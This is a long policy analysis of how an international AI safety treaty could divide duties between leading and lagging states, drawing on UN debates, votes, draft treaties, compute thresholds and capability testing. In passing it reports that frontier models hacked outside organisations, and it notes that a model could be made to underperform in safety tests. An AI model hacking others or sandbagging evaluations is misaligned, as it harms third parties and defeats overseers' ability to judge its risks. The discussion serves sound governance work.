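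Customers abroad lost the Anthropic models for nineteen days. A foreign company that had built a product on them had to wait or switch to a weaker model, and its government had no forum in which to object. This matters for access commitments, in which leading states promise to share models or computing power with others. A company's promise to serve lagging states gives them little assurance if the company's own government can suspend the service without explaining why.

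The US government may have had good reasons. Weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations, and a government that spots such a danger should be able to stop a release. An access commitment could allow a government to suspend access on safety grounds, provided the suspension also applied to domestic customers. Americans would then lose access too, which would discourage the US government from using safety as an excuse to put pressure on foreigners.

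### Comparing a threshold with a list of countries

The EU's threshold is in force and officials are using it, while the American caps were abandoned before they took effect. This is only weak evidence that thresholds are more acceptable, because the rules also imposed different burdens. The EU requires companies to do more work before selling a product, whereas the American caps would have limited what countries could buy. Governments would probably resent that more, even if the limit had depended on a threshold.

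The caps were also vulnerable because an outgoing administration had issued them, the next one was looking for Biden-era rules to cancel, and Nvidia was lobbying against them. The EU's rules survived partly because they had a stable legislature behind them and partly because no foreign government could repeal them. The leading state and its companies objected to the European threshold, while lagging states and the leading state's own exporters objected to the caps.

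Comparing parts of the same American rule avoids some of these problems. The rule set thresholds as well as a list of countries. For example, orders below 1,700 chips did not count, and the threshold for exporting model weights was 10^26 operations. The European commissioners and the Polish government protested about the list of countries. This comparison is also imperfect, since few European companies had weights that the export threshold would have covered.

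A list of second-tier states can cause resentment long before it limits any of them. Poland's reaction is still the clearest example. Its government objected to being ranked below its allies, even though the country was nowhere near owning 50,000 H100s in early 2025 and the cap would have restricted it little that year. Bechtel and Scheve's survey respondents likewise disliked a climate rule that singled out one group of countries.

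## What governments have said and how they have voted

No government has yet voted on a treaty that gives leading and lagging states different AI safety duties. Poland objected to its place in a rule the US had already written, but most lagging states have never faced such a rule. Governments now often raise AI at the United Nations. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the September 2026 debate there, counted 128 delegations that mentioned it, up from five four years earlier, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News.

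Speeches are a somewhat better guide to what a government would refuse than to what it would accept. A minister who has told the General Assembly that an arrangement is unjust will find it awkward to sign a treaty containing it, and opponents at home can quote the speech. Asking for money and a say in decisions carries no such risk, so speeches are a poor guide to what a government would accept. Governments raised four main objections in 2025 and 2026.

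| Objection | Who has raised it | Treaty terms that would probably provoke it |
|---|---|---|
| No voice | DR Congo, Barbados, South Africa | Rules that Washington and Beijing, or a club of rich states, write and then invite others to sign |
| No access | The Group of 77, Bangladesh | Safety duties without money or training, or limits on buying chips and models |
| Lost policy space, meaning less freedom to set one's own policies | India, Pakistan, Nigeria | A ban on training above a level that the leaders have already passed |
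| No international rules wanted | United States, Argentina | An international body with power over developers |

### What the Group of 77 asks for

The Group of 77 is a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that often negotiates at the UN together with China. Uruguay spoke for it in Geneva in July 2026 at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments exchange views. *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asks for lasting support for universities, research centres and regulators instead of isolated training courses, and for financing, technology transfer and fair access to data and infrastructure. It also asks that each government stay free to set its own policies.

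The Group endorsed safe and transparent AI under human oversight, and said that countries would need concrete support to put those principles into practice. Under the customs agreement, a poor country's Category C obligations do not take effect until it receives help, and the Group would probably welcome the same arrangement for AI.

The G77 has been less demanding about money than about rules. In May it told a preparatory session in New York that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with systemic risks. This was not necessarily a call for binding limits on frontier AI, because the passage concerned bias, surveillance and discrimination, not biological weapons or loss of control. On finance, the G77 said in January that money and technology should go "in particular from developed to developing countries". In July it left those words out and asked for "innovative voluntary financing options".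 It did not ask in any of the three statements for donors to pay fixed shares, as they do to the ozone fund.

The Group also did not mention common but differentiated responsibilities, although its members have defended the principle in climate talks for three decades. One reason may be that demanding heavier duties for every state that builds frontier AI would mean demanding them of China. A simpler explanation is that developing countries have no international AI duties yet, so they have nothing to seek relief from.

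The statements are also vague because they are compromises among governments with very different prospects in AI. They are good evidence that developing countries would refuse a treaty offering them no support, but they provide little evidence of how much support would be enough.

### Civil society and the climate principle

Two networks of campaign groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, did ask governments to base AI cooperation on the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*. They argue from what poor countries contribute to the industry now, such as badly paid labour for training models and the minerals, land, energy and water that data centres and chip factories need. This argument does not depend on historical pollution,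 so it avoids the difficulty that old training runs leave no stock of damage behind.

The networks mostly want support. They propose global commitments to help build locally led AI infrastructure in the South, and a public computing facility that researchers from developing countries could use, with a central hub coordinating a network of research centres. In Lean's account, they did not ask for lighter safety duties. They called for a worldwide moratorium, binding on developing countries too, on selling or using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as remote biometric recognition and AI-driven autonomous weapons. CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* adds that they object to the concentration of power in Chinese as well as American companies.

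The Group of 77 did not take up the campaigners' principle. The South Centre, a research body that developing countries run together, came closer to the campaigners on money. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the Centre asked for a Global Fund on AI and mandatory technology transfer, and proposed that countries treat their national data as a sovereign resource. It also wanted developing countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation methods.

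### A say in writing the rules

Some lagging states object less to the content of AI rules than to having too little part in writing them. DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". Dunya News reports that she also objected to developing countries receiving standards they had not properly helped to create. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects her speech and those of ten other governments.

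Taken literally, these governments' statements mean they would refuse even a generous treaty if Washington and Beijing drafted it alone, as the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the non-proliferation treaty. But Mottley asked for a chance to shape the rules, which is less than a veto. An open drafting conference might satisfy her. Giving every state a vote on where to set a compute threshold would go further, and the leading states would probably refuse it.

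DR Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their minerals. Congolese prime minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka specifically mentioned cobalt, and her country mines most of the world's supply. Unlike most lagging states, a mineral exporter has something to withhold if the leading states break their promises. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so an embargo would hurt carmakers and phone companies long before it slowed an AI developer.

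The UN's bodies partly address the complaint about voice, since every member state can attend the Global Dialogue. The G20 and G7 do not, because countries such as Barbados belong to neither. British prime minister Andy Burnham said the United Kingdom would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global AI principles and standards. Japan pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a code of conduct that began in the G7.

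### Pacing and gatekeeping

Pakistan has come closest to stating the terms on which a lagging state would support limits on frontier AI. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that his country took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, meaning to slow the development of the most capable models, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), Dar also raised the risks of misinformation and cyber-attacks. Pakistan's worry about exclusion is older than the debate about pacing. A year earlier its defence minister had told the Council that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", as Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* reported.

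A limit on the largest training runs would not in itself shut Pakistan out, though costly licensing might. Leading states might also comply with a pacing agreement by keeping their best models to themselves. Even if the agreement bound only those states, Pakistan would then lose access, much as foreign customers lost access to two Anthropic models for nineteen days in June 2026. To meet Dar's condition, a pacing agreement would have to settle who may use a model once it has passed its tests.

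Pakistan's concern about its own prospects has a practical basis. Its IT minister cited a $1 billion AI commitment in November, according to The Express Tribune's *'AI must not deepen inequality'* (2026). At $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 33,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three to four months at a third of full speed. Pakistan is unlikely to attempt such a run because it will need to spend much of the money on buildings, power and people. But a country not generally considered an AI power could come close to a fixed threshold of that size.

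India makes a stronger claim to policy space. Foreign minister S. Jaishankar said that every nation has a right to develop its own models to suit its own goals, and presented India as a partner for other developing countries rather than a recipient of help. India does not oppose rules in principle. A year earlier, its diplomat Sibi George had told the Security Council that India wanted governance and standards that address risks, with benefits accessible to all (George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*).

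India could probably accept testing and inspection duties that apply to any developer above a threshold, because it would keep the right to build frontier AI. It would be much less likely to accept a ban that preserved the American and Chinese lead. It has stayed outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century because the treaty allows only some states to have nuclear weapons.

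Nigeria sounded more hostile. Vice-President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's speech, said that Nigeria refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Yet Nigeria is drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found outside the leading states. The two positions are consistent if Nigeria wants to regulate foreign companies at home while opposing international limits on what it can obtain or build. A diplomat relying only on the speech would underestimate how much regulation Nigeria will accept.

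### The United States and other opponents of global control

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Late that year the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on military uses of AI, having supported a similar one in 2024. The American delegation argued that the resolution could start an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution mainly provided for three days of talks and a summary of them.

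In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to the Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). That September the United States again rejected international controls in the Security Council, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), and Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax".

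The US government voted against a panel of scientists, so it will not readily accept foreign inspectors. But it objects mainly to multilateral bodies, and it has been willing to discuss AI with China. Trump and Xi Jinping talked about cooperating on AI in Beijing in May 2026, and a Chinese spokesman said afterward that the two countries "should work together to promote the development and governance of AI" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*). The administration also restricts AI on its own authority, as its order to Anthropic showed. The record is therefore strong evidence that the United States would reject a UN agency with power over American companies, but weaker evidence that it would reject a deal with China that other countries could later join.

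American companies have asked for more than their government will support. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Security Council in September that the world needed common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) also quotes Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, who said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. All three have commercial interests in these proposals and concerns. Large developers can afford to meet testing standards that might keep out newcomers, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

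Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed AI rules on principle. He promised not to regulate pre-emptively, to limit the liability of companies operating with AI agents, and to give tax incentives. Most lagging states worry about missing out on AI, but Milei was inviting developers that find other countries' rules too strict. If a treaty exempted Argentina, developers could move there to avoid its obligations.

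### China's offer to lagging states

China supports global AI governance in the same meetings where the United States opposes it. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in the city (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. The organisation is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026), though Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

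Eight more states, including Viet Nam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Signing requires little of the other 37 until their legislatures act and someone funds the organisation. Still, it commits them to more than a speech would, and the organisation directly addresses the complaint about access.

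It offers much less on safety. The RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists its aims as international cooperation, wider access to AI, and safe and trustworthy systems. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source software. None of these would require a Chinese developer to admit an inspector or stop a training run. China has spoken more favourably of global rules than the United States has, but no proposal that would restrain Chinese companies has yet tested that support.

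The organisation could also make it harder to persuade lagging states to join a safety treaty. If they can get models, training and technical standards from Shanghai without accepting any safety duties, the treaty's members will have to offer them more to join. China could prevent this by making its help conditional on the same safety duties, but it would need a reason to, most likely an agreement with the United States.

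### Calls to control frontier models

Some lagging states want heavier duties on developers. On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched a *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which asks for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards. It also asks governments to explore an international institution. The Norwegian government counted 22 leaders in support at the launch, according to Jahangir and Hendrix, though their support commits them to very little. Neither Finland nor Norway has a frontier developer, so the testing they propose would fall almost entirely on companies in other countries.

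Finland and Norway, which are rich, ask the leading states for restraint, while Bangladesh and DR Congo, which are poor, ask mainly for technology, skills and a part in making the rules. Türkiye does not fit this pattern, since President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called for a UN convention on AI without focusing on help. Still, the difference suggests that "lagging states" would not bargain as one side. Finland might support a treaty that only imposed strict duties on the United States and China, while Bangladesh would want to know what it would receive.

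Guterres has tried to combine the two demands. In July he asked for harmonised rules and warned about the concentration of AI power in a few countries and companies (Pakistan Today's *UN chief calls for global AI rules* (2026)). In September he compared AI with climate change and said developing nations should have an equal voice on both. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Negotiators for the nuclear test ban finished a text by a deadline, but the nuclear powers had agreed to that deadline themselves. A secretary-general cannot impose one, and a call for a framework does not settle what each country would owe.

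### The vote on Russia's resolution

Within two days of that call, governments split over a resolution that only described the UN's role. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every member state, approved the Russian draft by 79 votes to 57. The UN counted 47 abstentions, though Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the text with Russia, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

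The draft would have the Assembly affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development, and support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented it as a vote for countries that want a digital future free from the dictates of a few states and corporations. According to Aleshin (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, the sponsors also stressed wider access for developing countries.

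A campaigner could present the 79 votes as the Global South's demand for fairer AI rules, and the 57 as the rich world's refusal. The reasons governments gave do not support that reading, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports them:

- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun.
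- The United Kingdom said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.
- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Mexico voted in favour, but asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

Only two states had voted against the panel's members in February, so at least 55 of the 57 states that opposed this resolution had not opposed the panel then. They were objecting to this text, and in some cases probably to its sponsor, which was at war in Ukraine. At the same meeting, the committee approved a resolution on trade and development by 134 votes to 3, so developing countries can win far more than 79 votes when they broadly agree on a text.

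The draft would create no safety duties for any state, so the vote does not show which governments support differentiated obligations. A state could oppose heavier duties on the leaders and still vote for the draft, or support them and vote against it, as Norway did within weeks of launching its appeal for control of frontier models. Russia's record is also mixed. It voted with the United States against the 2025 resolution on military AI and left military uses out of its own draft.

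Zambia abstained, complaining that poorer countries still had no guaranteed resources for taking a real part in the next Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. The Global Fund on AI was still only a proposal when the South Centre and DR Congo endorsed it that summer and autumn. Governments have promised far more money for AI at home. Pakistan's $1 billion alone is slightly more than the ozone fund's whole budget for 2024–2026.

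## How proposed AI treaties share out duties

Governments have voted on AI panels and dialogues, but researchers and campaigners have written the detailed plans for a treaty. Most of these plans would put the heaviest duties on whoever builds the strongest models. The plans differ on what should trigger those duties and on what a state without such developers should get for joining.

The plan closest to climate and trade law is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. It would assign duties by each country's development level, technical capacity and "governance foundation", citing as precedents common but differentiated responsibilities from climate law and special and differential treatment from trade law. It had one co-leader from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one from Cambridge, and it lists Alibaba Cloud,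 Tencent and MiniMax among its contributors.

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), written for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes a narrower treaty. Its binding rules would cover only loss of human control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to models that exceed a compute threshold, set between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, and have also shown exceptional capability. Outside these rules, states would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports, and each would decide everything else for itself.

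Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty. Government safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit the models above it, and states would pause development of any model the institutes judged too risky. The strictest plan is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban large training runs everywhere to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Other researchers want a framework convention, a broad treaty that states fill in later with detailed protocols.

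| Plan | What triggers heavy duties | What leaders owe | What lagging states get | How a state graduates | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | Development level, technical capacity, governance | Assess and manage frontier risks | Technology, funds, long-term training | No stated test | Damage to their reputation |
| ICT4Peace | 10^26 to 10^27 operations plus tested capability | Binding rules on extreme risks | Open models, shared computing, development finance | Automatically | Access is the main reason to join |
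| Conditional treaty | A threshold that safety institutes set | Audits, and a pause if a model looks too risky | Benefit-sharing, with no fixed amount | Automatically | Possible trade limits |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | 10^24 operations, for everyone | Stop larger training runs | Monitored chips and a vote | Same limits for all | No AI chips; force as a last resort |
| Framework convention | Later protocols | Later protocols | Market access, benefit-sharing | Later protocols | Less market access |

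### Equal limits with unequal effects

The draft superintelligence treaty formally applies the same rules to every member. Anyone may train a model using fewer than 10^22 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer's government must notify a new international agency in advance, and the run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. Training above 10^24 operations is illegal unless two-thirds of the agency's council approves an exception. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, must be kept at a declared, monitored site. A hidden cluster just under that limit would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations.

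These limits would restrict the leading states most, since their companies would have to stop the work that puts those states ahead. But under the draft, the companies could keep running their existing models and train them further with up to 10^23 operations. A lagging state could not train an equivalent, and could use a leader's model only if the owner agreed. This would create a privileged group, as the NPT's cut-off date did.

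Supporters of the draft could reply that it protects every state's survival, and that an uneven starting point hardly matters by comparison. This would persuade a government that shares their view of the danger, but one that thinks extinction very unlikely would see the draft as freezing the current ranking of states.

The draft's voting rules are more favorable to lagging states. Five seats on its fifteen-member council are reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and ten are elected by region. The council decides most matters by simple majority, and no member has a veto. The United States and China would hold two of the fifteen votes, so lagging states could change the thresholds even if both countries objected.

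The rules on equipment trade would bring back some inequality. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but before a member bought chipmaking machines, the agency would assess the risk that it might divert them or leave the treaty. India would have to pass this test to build its own chip industry, while the Netherlands, which already has one, would face it only when buying more machines.

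### Making it costly to stay out

Under *Article I* of the draft, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Exporters would normally have to refuse to sell these chips to non-members. Even ordinary chips made with processes from about 2011 onwards, including those in any recent phone, could go to non-members only with the agency's authorisation.

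Denying chips to outsiders helps meet the participation condition by reducing the value of staying out rather than raising the return from joining. The threat is believable for the same reason as the ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders, because selling chips to an outsider would add to the seller's own danger. It works only while members control the supply, which runs through Taiwan, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. If the treaty were open only to states, negotiators would have to settle Taiwan's position before members could cut off outsiders.

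The draft allows much harsher measures if a state, member or not, seems about to build superintelligence. Other states could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, attack them. Barrett's point that harsher threats are usually less believable applies here, at least against a state with nuclear weapons. A weaker state would have more reason to believe the threat, so the neutrally worded rule would in practice mostly constrain lagging states. A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and let the agency remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

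Scholefield and colleagues review a plan by Trager and others that has milder penalties. An international body would certify countries that enforce its safety standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and benefit-sharing are the most promising incentives, but their own treaty doesn't set an amount for either. The World Internet Conference would publish assessments of each country's participation and compliance, so that a bad record hurts that country's reputation. Clubs such as the G7 left most countries out of their AI initiatives, so scoring participation could punish countries for being excluded.

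### What a framework convention decides early

Under a framework convention, states first agree on aims, principles and institutions, then negotiate protocols with exact duties. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas favour this form because it can include firm duties where governments are ready and looser ones where they are not. They would list the protocols in advance, with a timetable for each, to keep the convention from staying vague. Cass-Beggs and others list nine possible protocols. They would allow AI development above a "tolerable" level of risk only in a joint international laboratory, and ban it above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards exist.

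The 1992 climate convention was also a framework, and its lists of countries determined which ones would have binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol. An AI framework convention could therefore leave the numerical details for later, but it would have to decide early whether duties depend on a country's status or on what its developers do. If it sorted countries into developed and developing, every later protocol would start from that division.

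Speed is also a problem when governments agree on a convention first and a protocol later. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol five years after the climate convention, and it took another seven to enter into force. The process can be faster, as the Montreal Protocol followed the 1985 ozone convention by only two and a half years, but even that is a long time in AI development.

### How regulators pick out the most dangerous banks

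Stauffacher takes his model from banking. After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators agreed on common rules for the banks whose collapse could bring down others across the world, and left most other banking rules to each country. They call them global systemically important banks, and there are about thirty. The regulators choose them every year in four steps:

1. They score each large bank on its size, its links to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, the complexity of its business, and its activity abroad. Each score is the bank's share of the total for all large banks.
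2. They average the five scores. A bank with an average of 1.3% or more goes on the list.
3. Supervisors can add a bank below that line if they judge that its failure would do similar damage.
4. Each listed bank must hold extra capital to absorb losses, starting at 1% of its assets after weighting them for risk. It also gets closer supervision and must plan for its own orderly closure.

For example, a bank with shares of 4%, 2%, 1%, 1% and 2% averages 2%, so it goes on the list in the lowest band. If its risk-weighted assets are €500 billion, it needs €5 billion of extra capital.

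The capital surcharge on global systemically important banks puts a heavier duty on the strongest banks without restricting the others. It also adjusts well as countries develop. The first list of these banks, in 2011, included one Chinese bank, and the 2023 list included five. Nobody had to decide whether China was a developed country, because the surcharge depends on each bank's score.

National status did affect the timetable for a related rule, which requires these banks to hold debt that investors lose money on if the bank fails. Most had to comply from 2019, but those based in emerging economies, in practice the Chinese ones, had until 2025.

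Other parts of the precedent fit AI less well. The bank rules are not a treaty, and each country has to write them into its own law. Regulators can score banks because banks publish audited accounts, and the regulators agreed on the rules just after seeing the damage a large failure can do. Scholefield and colleagues expect people may take AI risk seriously only after concrete harm, so they want mandatory incident reports to begin before any treaty. Bank scores are also relative, which keeps the list short as the industry grows, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer once better models appear.

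Stauffacher concludes that an AI treaty should cover a model only if it meets both a compute threshold and a standard of demonstrated capability. The bank rules are looser, because supervisors can add a bank that falls short on the numbers.

### Three models under four triggers

Suppose a treaty sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, and three developers finish models in the same month. An American company trains one of the most capable models in the world with 6 × 10^25 operations. A Chinese company trains a similarly capable model with 4 × 10^25. A state-backed consortium in India uses 2 × 10^26 but has poorer data and less experienced engineers, so its model is clearly weaker than the other two.

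| Trigger | American model | Chinese model | Indian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list naming the United States and China | Full duties | Full duties | None, and none for later models |
| Each state declares its own status | Full duties | Depends on what Beijing declares | None |
| Compute alone | None | None | Full duties |
| Compute or tested capability | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties, unless tests show the model is weak |

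The fixed list correctly identifies the leading states this month, but it fails when the consortium's next model catches up, because India can be added only if it agrees. Under self-declaration, the governments with the most to gain from a lighter status decide their own status.

A compute threshold alone gives the worst result in this case, because only the lagging state's developer has duties, and its model is the least dangerous. An Indian minister could fairly complain that the treaty penalized his country for being inefficient. Stauffacher's condition, which requires both high compute and high capability, would cover none of the three, because the American and Chinese models used too little compute and the Indian one is too weak.

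Developers already build frontier models with less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that these include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Kaplan's count includes the later stages of training, which developers might otherwise have left out. Most of the year's Claude models would therefore have fallen outside Stauffacher's binding core, even at the lowest threshold he suggests.

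backslashN called the statement very bad news for agreements that rely on tracking compute. One reply was that "most" leaves room for a few larger models, probably Anthropic's strongest, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. The same reply guessed that a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations earlier might need only a third as many with newer methods. If so, a line at 10^26 barely catches that capability today and will miss it after one more improvement of the same size. Another reply pointed out that a secret project also becomes easier, which would shorten any pause. In Gan's model, the growing stock of chips shortens a pause in the same way, so the two effects would add up.

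Lowering the threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations would cover all three models in the example. A much lower threshold would also cover people who don't need to be inspected. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Sixteen H100s at full speed reach 10^21 in under 18 hours, so a university in almost any lagging state could cross the lowest of these thresholds by accident.

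### Testing what a model can do

A treaty can use a low compute threshold to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide who carries the heavy duties. In the example, all three developers would report their runs because each passed the 10^25 threshold. Testers would then find two models at the frontier and one well behind it. The Indian consortium or a common fund would pay for the consortium's report and a round of tests.

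This relies heavily on the tests, which are not very reliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of questions can change a model's score considerably, and Britain's safety institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A developer that wants a low score could also give testers a version that performs below its best. Public testers would therefore need deep access, including permission to train the model further and see what it can then do.

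A test used to trigger inspections can be less conclusive than one used to certify safety. Righetti argues that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, while one that can is not necessarily dangerous. Some harmless models would therefore be inspected, which wastes money but does not let a dangerous model through.

Timing is a harder problem, because a developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, but nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. Duties that apply during training, such as securing the model against theft, therefore have to be triggered by the compute threshold. The conditional treaty would add tests at intervals during development, so that a model cannot become dangerous long before anyone checks.

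The wording of the capability standard also affects which developers it covers. Stauffacher asks for capability "well beyond the prior state of the art". Under that wording, if an American model qualified in March, a Chinese model that matched it in April would not. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince a government, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. That kind of standard stays fixed when the frontier moves, so it would gradually cover developers in lagging states as methods spread, but only once their models posed the same danger.

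In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure. Laboratories would agree on limits expressed partly as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A staff member of the evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), called perplexity a much better measure than compute, because much of AI's progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

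Perplexity would place the American and Chinese models above the Indian one if their advantage came from the first stage of training. It would not detect an advantage from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code or solve problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but cautioned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Because perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, a limit based on it alone could push developers to rely more on that stage. Perplexity could therefore help decide which models to test, but a treaty could not safely let a good score replace the tests.

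### Where China belongs

China is a leading state in AI but a developing country in ozone, climate and trade law. The World Internet Conference's three criteria support different conclusions about its duties. China's technical capacity is second only to the United States', but its income per person is far below the American level, and "governance foundation" is vague enough to fit almost any reading. The report does not rank the criteria, so China could accept the principle and still claim lighter duties.

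One sentence in the report, however, assigns responsibility for assessing and governing frontier models to "technologically leading developers." On a plain reading, that includes Chinese companies, several of which contributed to the report. Contributors do not necessarily endorse every line, and the Chinese government has not adopted the report. Still, a Chinese institution's text that ties this duty to developers is useful to a negotiator, because it lets China accept the duty without giving up its status as a developing country.

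Washington would probably still want that status settled, as it has at the WTO, but a treaty based on model tests would not need to classify China for safety purposes. In the example, the Chinese company carries full duties because of its model's score, just as five Chinese banks hold extra capital because of their own scores. Stauffacher argues that rules become negotiable between rivals when they depend on what a system can do and apply identically to American, Chinese, European and open models.

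A country's status still matters for funding. The draft superintelligence treaty would base members' contributions on the UN's budget scale, which reflects national income with a discount for countries with low income per person. China paid about 1% of the UN's regular budget in 2000 and pays 20% for 2025 to 2027, close to the American 22%. It is now the second-largest contributor, though it still calls itself a developing country. Using the same scale in an AI treaty would make China a large contributor to the inspection fund.

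China could accept the same duties as the United States but ask for six more years to meet them, as emerging-economy banks got under the bank rules. Giving those banks more time to build up debt did little harm to anyone else, but six more years without inspection of frontier models would cover the whole period the treaty is meant to deal with. A longer timetable could therefore reasonably apply to China's contributions but not to inspections of its models.

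China would also need a body to run the tests. Scholefield and colleagues noted in early 2025 that it had no official national safety institute, though researchers had identified five bodies that did parts of the work. They also report that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, and would have to accept one another's results. Lagging states would then have to trust an American institute's tests of American models and a Chinese institute's tests of Chinese models, unless the treaty gave them places on the testing teams or let a third country's experts repeat some of the tests.

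### Whether access would spread the danger

Stauffacher thinks most nations will reject binding rules that seem to stop them from catching up with the leaders, so he would include access to AI in the same agreement. Citing the disappointment over Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, he wants that access to be "real, funded, and early". He proposes help with adapting open models, regional computing centres and public money for fully open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. The World Internet Conference also proposes development funds, bonds and debt relief for countries that meet targets for building technical capacity.

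Some of this could spread the danger the treaty exists to contain, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The American model in the example used too little compute to fall under Stauffacher's binding core, so the company could release the weights worldwide as a public good without breaking the treaty.

Shared computing raises a similar problem. A regional centre with 10,000 H100s running at a third of full speed could repeat the American company's training run in about seven months. Its members would still need the methods and the staff, which the Indian consortium in the example lacked despite having more compute. They could acquire both, because methods spread and the centre would exist to train staff.

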